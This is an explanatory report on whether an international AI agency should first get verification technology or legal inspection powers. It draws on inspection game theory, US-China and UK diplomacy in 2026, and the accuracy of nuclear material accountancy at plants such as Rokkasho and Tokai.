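# Which should come first for an international AI agency: verification technology or legal authority?

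## What verifying an AI agreement would require

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could, for example, cap the size of new models or require the reporting of large training runs. Each country that signed would want to know whether the others were complying. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of compliance. In the nuclear field, much of this work falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that scholars and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have looked to the agency as a model for AI.

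A government can promise more when it can check whether a rival is complying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that cross borders, because each side would have better grounds for believing that the other was keeping its promises.

Verification depends on both powers and tools. Verification powers are an agency's legal rights to demand declarations, enter sites, take measurements and report breaches. Verification tools are the instruments, records and analytical methods that turn access into evidence. A health inspector who may enter any restaurant kitchen but has no thermometer or laboratory will notice a dirty floor and miss salmonella. If a laboratory can detect salmonella but its staff may not enter the kitchen, they can still buy a meal and test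 it. States do roughly the same when they monitor a closed country with their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which arms-control treaties call "national technical means".

Engineers have prototypes and pilot projects for verifying an AI agreement, but no equipment that an inspector could take into a rival country's data centre and rely on. The question is therefore whether governments should give an agency its legal powers now and hope that the tools mature, or build the tools first.

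### The powers

Arms-control bodies have used five main powers, and an AI agency would probably want some version of each.

- It could demand declarations, meaning that a state must list its data centres, its AI chips or its large training runs. Most other checks start from this list, since an inspector needs something to compare the world with.
- It could carry out routine inspections of the declared sites, on a schedule the state knows about.
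- It could inspect at short notice, perhaps in places the state never declared. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of notifying the country, according to Wasil.
- It could monitor continuously, with cameras, seals or sensors that stay behind when the inspectors go home.
- It could report a breach to the other parties, or to the United Nations Security Council.

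Verification stops at the last of these. The IAEA inspects, weighs the evidence and makes recommendations, but Wasil stresses that it has no authority to intervene or punish anyone. The OPCW can go a little further, and it suspended Syria's privileges in 2021. Stricter measures then failed in the Security Council, where Russia, which holds a veto, backed Syria. An AI agency with excellent powers and tools would likewise produce findings, and governments would decide how to respond.

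### The tools

AI verification tools fall into three groups. Compute accounting tracks AI chips and the work they do, so that undeclared use of compute (the processing power used to train or run AI models) shows up as a gap in the records. Hardware attestation is signed evidence from a device about its identity, location or the software it is running. Model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do.

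The tools an inspector needs depend on the claim being checked. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo gives the example of a claim that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. Checking this would require compute accounting and attestation. Another example is a claim that the chips are running a particular model that has passed certain tests. An inspector would then need an evaluation good enough for a pass to be meaningful, plus attestation that nobody had swapped the model afterwards. Amodo builds such tools and so has an interest in government demand for them, but it does not present them as sufficient. It expects them to be used alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

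### One rule, and what an inspector would have to learn

Suppose an agreement required only that every training run above 10^25 FLOP be declared. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step and the usual unit for counting training computation. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to flag models that may carry systemic risk.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as a yardstick for computing capacity, can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. A well-run training job might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 290,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on ten thousand H100s or about nine and a half months on a thousand.

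Suppose a state declares a training run and an inspector wants to check its stated size. One method is to count the chips, find out how long they ran and multiply, as in the calculation above. The weak point is the 40% figure. If the inspector knows only that the true figure is between 30% and 50%, 290,000 chip-days could mean anything from 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run could be on either side of the line. A second method starts from the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data), so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens. If the two methods agree, the inspector can be fairly confident in the result. But the second method relies on figures that developers treat as trade secrets, and it verifies little if the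 inspector has to take the developer's word for them.

The harder case is the run that nobody declared. To rule it out, an inspector would have to learn:

- where the country's AI chips are, including any that its companies rent abroad or that smugglers brought in;
- what the large clusters of chips were doing, because the chips that train a model can also serve it to customers, and the rule covers only training;
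- whether several smaller jobs were really one. Four jobs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each stay under the line, and together they exceed it.

No instrument can settle that last question alone. Developers train models in stages, sometimes at more than one site, and they may use one model to write training data for the next. Whether all this counts as one run is a matter of definition that negotiators would have to decide before engineers could build anything to measure a run.

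Inspectors may also arrive too late to see a violation. A week after a forbidden training run has ended, they will find the same racks of chips as before. The main traces are the logs and the finished model, and the developer holds both. For this rule, occasional visits are therefore much less useful than continuous monitoring or records that the developer cannot secretly alter.

Verifying this rule would require little model evaluation, because the rule concerns the amount of computation rather than what the model can do. A surprisingly capable model might still make an inspector suspect an undeclared training run. By contrast, verifying a ban on releasing models that can help someone make a biological weapon would mostly involve evaluation.

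### Three possible orders

Governments could start with legal authority by founding an agency with rights of declaration and inspection, accepting that its early inspections would be crude and expecting better tools to follow. The argument for this is partly political, since rival states are rarely willing to sign anything and the opportunity may pass before the technology is ready. It is also practical, since inspectors inside data centres would learn what they need to measure, and an agency with a budget could pay for the instruments. But inspections that cannot tell compliance from cheating may give false reassurance or lead to accusations that nobody can resolve. A state might also reasonably object to opening its most valuable facilities to inspectors who cannot conclude anything from the visit.

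They could instead start with the tools, and negotiate once a credible method of checking exists. This avoids asking a government to trust a rival it cannot check, and research can begin without a treaty. But it is hard to know which tools to build. Amodo says that some of its tools are general but others fit only one claim, and that it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. This is a problem for a plan that puts tools entirely first, because the people who could answer are largely the people who would negotiate the rules. Waiting is also risky if AI development moves faster than the work on verification.

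Verification technology and legal authority could also develop together. Under a phased mandate, an agency's powers would grow in stages when stated conditions were met. The agency might begin with declarations and a few agreed visits, then gain the right to monitor a data centre continuously once a monitoring device had withstood attempts to fool it. Someone would still have to judge whether the device had passed, and a state that preferred a weak agency would have a strong incentive to say it had not.

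Whether verification technology or legal authority should come first depends mostly on how much an inspector can learn with poor instruments and how far the instruments can improve without an inspector's access.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No international agreement gives an agency powers of this kind over AI. There is only a request from AI industry staff, a bilateral dialogue and a British proposal.

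On 28 July 2026, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. It did not ask any company to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, put the number at 1,324 a few days later. Nolan explains that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral party that can confirm that everyone has slowed at the same time. The request is closest to the tools-first order,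 though "governance tools" presumably includes institutions too.

In the main development between governments, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials on 20 September that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. That exclusion could matter later, since compute accounting starts with knowing who has which chips.

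Later that week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up the channel and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, as Stan pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As described so far, the channel resembles a weak form of declaration, because each side reports on itself and the other gains no right to check. The dialogue is slightly more relevant to verification tools, since Bessent said that the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should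 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His reported remarks included no way of checking compliance. This would be very hard to verify, because a strike that an officer approved can look the same from outside as one that nobody approved.

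The two governments also differ on whether their talks should lead to global rules. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The United States seems unlikely to accept an agency with inspection rights while it holds that position.

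Britain is trying anyway to get agreement on principles. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain would pursue his proposed "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The independent checks come closest to verification, but their value would depend heavily on who carried them out and what the checkers had a right to see. Burnham's government has put this effort ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*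 (2026).

Its prospects are uncertain. Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. On 4 December the Greek news site Enikos, drawing on a Politico story, described American reservations, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable (*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

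## Theory: when an inspection power works without good instruments

An inspector can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Game theorists have studied how many catches are enough. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) traces the first serious work on the subject to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned it. The models are crude, but they show when inspections can work with poor instruments.

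### The simplest inspection game

Suppose a state would gain G from a breach that nobody detects and would lose L if inspectors caught it. Complying is worth zero. If inspectors detect a breach with probability p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

The state has no reason to cheat when this comes to zero or less, which happens when

p ≥ G / (G + L).

Avenhaus derives the same condition, written in terms of the chance that inspectors miss a breach.

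If G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2, so inspectors who miss four breaches out of five still deter the state. If the breach is instead worth 160, perhaps because a hidden training run might bring a lasting military lead, and the penalty stays at 40, the threshold rises to 160/200, or 0.8. The same inspectors with the same instruments then no longer deter the state. To make a detection probability of 0.2 sufficient again, the other parties would have to raise the penalty to 640.

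Whether crude tools suffice therefore depends heavily on the rule. A state gains little by filing an incident report late, but it might gain a great deal by secretly training the most capable model in the world. Negotiators can also try to reduce what a state would gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests preferring the agreement under which defecting first would least improve a country's chance of winning the race.

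The penalty gets less attention in writing about AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, covers detection but leaves open what response would deter a violator. This is a large gap, because a small penalty weakens deterrence as much as a large prize does. With G still at 10, cutting L from 40 to 2.5 also raises the threshold to 0.8. A state with a friend on the Security Council might reasonably expect a penalty closer to 2.5.

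The p in the formula is the chance that the inspection system as a whole detects a violation. A sensible cheat looks for the least watched route, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats p as roughly the detection chance of the system's weakest part. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a forbidden run in a declared data centre and a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre, p is about 0.1.

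### Deterring a breach and stopping one

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of game to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time and starts racing again. The threshold for the chance of timely detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

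With so little monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time. That would probably not reassure a defence ministry, especially one that suspects the rival's leaders do not calculate as the model assumes. Under Gan's formula, holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

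Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's scenario, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the weaker one could catch up in less than six months. Inspectors would then have to work about twice as intensively to deter the same breach. After about 19 months, monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

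Gan makes clear that the dates come from illustrative payoffs, so month 19 should not be used to plan a treaty. The direction of the change seems more robust. If computing capacity keeps growing, an agency that starts with barely adequate tools will soon have inadequate ones unless somebody improves them.

### False alarms

Instruments also flag states that have done nothing wrong. Some of these false alarms are unavoidable because of measurement error, as nuclear inspectors find when they account for plutonium and uranium.

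Suppose an agency inspects 1,000 sites, of which 20 are hiding a breach. Its test detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. The test will produce 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms will be false. That share rises as more sites comply. If only two sites were hiding a breach, about 96% of the alarms would be false.

A legal right to return can remove many of the false alarms. If inspectors repeat the test at the 67 flagged sites, and the errors in the two rounds are unrelated, about 16 real breaches and two or three false alarms will remain. The agency misses two more breaches than before, but most of its accusations are now correct. However, the errors may well be related, because a legitimate job whose power use resembles training on one visit will probably resemble it on the next. The follow-up visit should therefore examine different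 evidence, such as logs or interviews with staff, and the agency needs the right to demand it.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If a false alarm costs a compliant state as much as a real one, and the false-alarm rate is a, the threshold becomes

p ≥ (G + aL) / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 40, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the required detection probability from 0.2 to 0.24, and a 20% rate raises it to 0.36. Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm harms the state less than a proven breach does, which would make these increases smaller.

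Avenhaus also considers an inspector that can decide each time whether to verify. If the state always complies, verification produces only false alarms, so the inspector would rather stop. But once the inspector stops, the state gains by cheating. Steady compliance is therefore not a stable outcome of this game. It becomes one if the inspector credibly announces in advance that it will always verify, and chooses a suitable false-alarm rate.

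A treaty can make that announcement credible by obliging the agency to inspect on a fixed schedule. This is probably game theory's best argument for settling legal authority early. For the argument to hold, the instruments need only clear the threshold.

### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

In the games above, inspection does an honest state no harm, apart from false alarms and perhaps the expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) adds the harm of lost secrets. In its model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. When a state's secrets are close to what the inspectors need to see, there may be no level of access that meets both conditions.

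Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, the two states can always make a deal, and they never need perfect monitoring to do so. So in their theory, the information that inspectors pick up along the way blocks agreements.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of its Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam Hussein, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. This was in effect a false alarm, which better instruments would not have prevented.

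Democracies have resisted access as well. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. American officials had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This better tool reduced the access that inspectors needed, but it was not the only cause of the agreement. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was exaggerating the risks of inspection.

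Many governments avoid the issue by agreeing to no checks. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and called this a political choice.

An international agency might ease the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could be given access and report only whether the state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to keep everything else it learned secret, and Iraq's experience with United Nations inspectors gives reason to doubt that they would.

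### Where AI fits among dual-use technologies

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much else an inspector might learn.

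Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But the technology is isolated from most other military and economic activity, so inspectors in an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks. Vaynman and Volpe think this isolation helps explain why governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections.

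Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement only on biological weapons, and that treaty has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group and predict "insurmountable challenges" for controls. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of which systems they have.

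Vaynman and Volpe's forecast seems too pessimistic about a rule on large training runs. They are mainly concerned with military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the code, and their forecast is more convincing for a rule about what a military model may do. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of power and a building to put them in. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Baker's argument that AI verification might become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrated on chips. Integration remains a problem under both rules, because a single cluster can serve commercial customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces.

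A technology can also become easier to limit by agreement. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets themselves, since the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos that no longer looked like space-launch sites. On either account, technical change made a deal possible without inspectors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also describes Hickey's proposal to bring about a similar change deliberately, by making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

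### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in AI an improvement on one verification problem can make another worse.

According to this argument, a government that fears what a rival could infer from monitoring data will restrict the data, which leaves more doubt about whether the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the original fear. How much doubt to accept is a political decision, as it was in 1963, when the United States wanted seven test-ban inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

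AI can speed up the loop. Software that is good at spotting a hidden training run may also be good at using chip outages and power use to work out how quickly a country could mobilise its computing capacity. A government also has to consider future software, because the rival can store today's data and reanalyse it later.

Daley's mechanism is plausible, but the essay does not show the whole loop operating in a real AI agreement because none exists. The missile-factory sensor is a partial counterexample, since it reduced both doubt and disclosure. It could do both because it gave one narrow answer, whereas detailed records of chip use raise many other questions. Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says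 this does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

This changes what engineers should build under a tools-first plan, because a detector that leaks very little information might be better for diplomacy than a more sensitive one that leaks more.

### Can physical access replace missing technology?

The main case for giving an agency powers before the tools are ready comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that most of the methods they examine need years of research, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology.

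One way to track where a country's AI chips are is to use chips that prove their own location remotely, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the proof. Inspectors could instead visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin immediately.

Inspectors could also partly solve the harder problem of showing that known chips are not training a large model. They could limit the network connections between groups of chips. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a model together efficiently. This would require physical access and probably minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to the developer's code.

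*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a later draft treaty that would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. Meanwhile, the parties would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which should allow fewer inspections later. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

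The argument holds for counting chips but fails for some other tasks. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the science of model evaluation is too immature to verify many important properties, even if inspectors could be sure they had the right model. For example, an inspector cannot tell by looking at a server whether the model on it could help someone design a pathogen.

Between these extremes, access can make up for a poor instrument, but inspectors have to visit more sites. Suppose a state has hidden a breach at one of its sites, and inspectors visit a random sample of them. The probability of detection is the share of sites they visit multiplied by the chance that their instrument recognises the breach when they visit the right site.

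| Chance that the instrument recognises a breach | Share of sites needed for p = 0.2 | Share of sites needed for p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | Not achievable |
| 40% | 50% | Not achievable |
| 90% | 22% | 89% |

When the stakes are low, inspectors with the worst instrument can match those with the best one only by entering more than three times as many sites. When the stakes are high, they cannot match them even with access to every site. If the instrument's misses were random, four visits with the 40% instrument would detect a breach 87% of the time. But a state that has found a way to fool the instrument once can presumably do it again.

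States are also most likely to refuse the extra access. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to the places where its leader was vulnerable, and the United States gave up on unrestricted inspections when it considered opening its own factories to them. Immature tools therefore make the same assurance politically harder to obtain. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will", so their argument shows what governments could do once they had agreed to the extra access, but gives little reason to expect them to agree.

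The risk of admitting inspectors does vary. A data centre that did no military or intelligence work would be much less sensitive than one that mixed such work with other uses, and an agreement could require the separation. Some states may even want inspectors. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

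### What the models take for granted

All these calculations need values for G and L, and nobody knows how to measure either for a superpower considering a secret AI project. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates two kinds of problem. When the aim is to find a breach as quickly as possible, the best inspection plan depends only on technical quantities, such as detection probabilities. Whether a state will comply also depends on political quantities.

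The required detection probability depends heavily on those political quantities. Gan's example gives each country a value of 4 for strategic control, though Gan says no evidence guides that choice. Doubling the value to 8, with everything else unchanged, raises the required probability from 32% to 50%.

The models also assume that both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race. Daley points out that verification cannot create this preference. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent may value surprise too much to accept any monitoring, however good the instruments. Even when both countries prefer restraint and the monitoring is adequate, racing remains a possible equilibrium in Gan's game, because neither country wants to be the only one that stops.

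Preferences can change for reasons the games leave out. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. If the same holds for AI, governments might get their chance to sign an agreement well before the instruments are ready, or years afterwards.

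## Measurement record: how nuclear material accountancy works and how accurate it is

Nuclear inspectors have to achieve the chance of detection that game theorists can assume. At some plants they can calculate it, because they know roughly how large their measurement errors are. Their main method is nuclear material accountancy, which means measuring and recording nuclear material so that losses from a facility's inventory show up. It resembles a company's stock audit, except that some of the material sticks to the inside of the pipes. Accountancy is the basis of the IAEA's system of checks, known as safeguards.

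### How the accounts work

The IAEA first divides a facility into material balance areas, using design information that the state supplies. It also picks the points where the operator must measure whatever enters or leaves each area. The operator keeps a ledger of every receipt, shipment and known loss, such as radioactive decay. Usually once a year, the operator also clears out the process equipment and measures everything on hand, which gives the physical inventory. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines the gap between the ledger and the physical inventory as material unaccounted for, or MUF:

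MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 540 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 60 kg. That would be enough for several bombs, but the plutonium may not have left the plant. Some may be stuck to equipment or in waste drums, or the measurements may be slightly off. The IAEA expects a nonzero MUF at plants that handle powders and liquids. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

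All these figures come from the operator, who might be lying, so inspectors compare the records with one another and then check some of the material themselves. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes three levels of checking. Counting the containers shows whether any are missing. Weighing them and measuring their radiation, which has an error of 1–10%, can show that one is half empty. Laboratory analysis of samples, which has an error of 0.1–1%, can show that the operator has slightly misstated the contents of all of them.

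A cheat can hide a theft by leaving a gap in the books and hoping it passes for measurement error, or by falsifying the ledger so that the books balance. In the second case, only the inspectors' measurements of their independent samples would show that the material is missing.

Inspectors cannot measure everything again on each visit, so they put seals on containers and leave cameras in the storage areas. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. If the seal is intact and the camera footage shows nothing unusual, inspectors keep the earlier measurement. If someone has broken the seal, even by accident, they have to measure the contents again.

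### What the inspectors are trying to detect

The IAEA's benchmark is the significant quantity, its estimate of how much nuclear material a state could make a bomb from. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for material lost in processing.

Inspectors also have deadlines. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary set a goal of detecting the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for material that needed further enrichment or time in a reactor. These deadlines roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components, though the IAEA puts that time at only 7–10 days for plutonium that is already metal.

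No inspector can promise certainty, so there are also goals for probability. The IAEA plans its sampling for either a "high" detection probability of 90% or a "low" one of 20%, and usually keeps false alarms to 5% or less. Its outside advisers recommended 90–95% detection, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

### The sum for a large reprocessing plant

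These goals are hardest to meet at a reprocessing plant, which chops up used reactor fuel, dissolves it and separates out the plutonium. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Johnson, who used to lead the IAEA's safeguards project there, writes in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009) that this fuel would contain about 8,000 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error in the balance would come to 80 kg.

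If 80 kg is the standard deviation, the rest follows from the bell curve. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must ignore any MUF below 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. For a 95% chance of exceeding that alarm level, the true loss has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above it. The loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore

3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg = 263 kg,

or about 33 significant quantities.

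The annual balance would probably not reveal a theft of less than half that amount. The chance of an alarm is about 20% for a loss of 64 kg and only 6% for a loss of 8 kg, one bomb's worth. Since the alarm would go off 5% of the time with nothing missing, the balance provides almost no evidence of whether 8 kg has been stolen. In the inspection game with false alarms, a 6% chance of detection would deter a state only if the penalty were more than 80 times the gain.

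Published estimates are close to this. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got 246 kg from the same formula in 1990, which implies a slightly lower throughput. According to Kuperman and colleagues, Johnson later acknowledged that even an error of 0.7–0.8% would leave Rokkasho far from the goal. At that error, the formula gives a minimum detectable loss of 184–211 kg. Detecting a loss of 8 kg would require an error of about 0.03%, which is smaller than a good laboratory can achieve on a single sample.

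Lyman and Kuperman are critics of civilian plutonium use, but people who helped to build the system agree with them on this point. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that everyone had always recognised that the available measurements could not statistically detect the loss of a significant quantity at a commercial-scale plant.

Because the error is a percentage, it amounts to much less plutonium at a small plant. The table applies the 1% error to three plants, using capacities from Ehinger and Johnson. Tokai's fuel is assumed to be about 1% plutonium, like Rokkasho's.

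| Plant | Plutonium per year at full capacity | 1% error | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany (closed) | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg | 1.2 |
| Tokai, Japan | about 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg | 4 |
| Rokkasho, Japan | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |

Accountancy nearly met its goal at Karlsruhe. It fell behind as plants grew, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb stayed the same.

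Better instruments have not closed the gap. The IAEA's benchmark error for a plutonium reprocessing plant dates from the 1970s and was still 1% in the 2022 glossary. For a time the agency judged itself by a looser standard, based on what its instruments could detect. Lyman says this standard had apparently disappeared by 1991, and suspects that dropping it also hid an embarrassing number.

### Discrepancies at real plants

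The best-documented case is a plant at Tokai that made reactor fuel from plutonium. By 1994 its material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg. Most of this was probably powder stuck inside gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder in place, but its error was about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

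Inspectors wanted the operator to use a more accurate method that was already available, which was to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the powder and analyse it chemically. Kuperman and colleagues report that the operator refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on replacing old gloveboxes, and by November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg. That was more than two years after the disclosure, against a detection goal of one month. In this case the IAEA seems to have lacked leverage over the operator more than it lacked technology.

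In January 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the incoming fuel should have contained, a shortfall of nearly 3%. Part of the discrepancy arose because reactor operators only calculate how much plutonium their used fuel contains, while the reprocessing plant measures it after dissolving the fuel. Ehinger and Johnson note that the IAEA found consistent biases for each type of reactor.

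A few months later, Japan cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. These figures may well be right, but Kuperman and colleagues reasonably ask how anyone could know them so exactly. The IAEA's benchmark error for a waste store is 25%, which would be about 26 kg on the 106 kg in liquid waste, or three significant quantities.

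A leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant tested whether the accounts would reveal a real loss. A pipe feeding one of the plant's measuring tanks began to leak in 2004 and eventually spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The accountants noticed the discrepancy before any safety alarm revealed the leak, but only after eight months. The plant was under European safeguards with the same one-month goal, and its operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

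### What frequent balances and cameras add

One remedy is to close the balance more often. In a week, Rokkasho at full capacity would process about 154 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. By the same formula, inspectors could then detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. Miller also found that weekly inventories would be enough. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that took one every week would have no time to process fuel.

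Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by estimating how much material is in the tanks and columns while the plant runs. Ehinger and Johnson describe checks at Rokkasho about every ten days, timed for when most of the plutonium is in vessels that inspectors can measure. These estimates are less precise than measurements made after a clean-out. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 6% error for one of the plant's monitoring systems. With that error, 50 kg of plutonium inside the equipment would be uncertain by 3 kg, which alone would raise the smallest detectable loss to about 10 kg.

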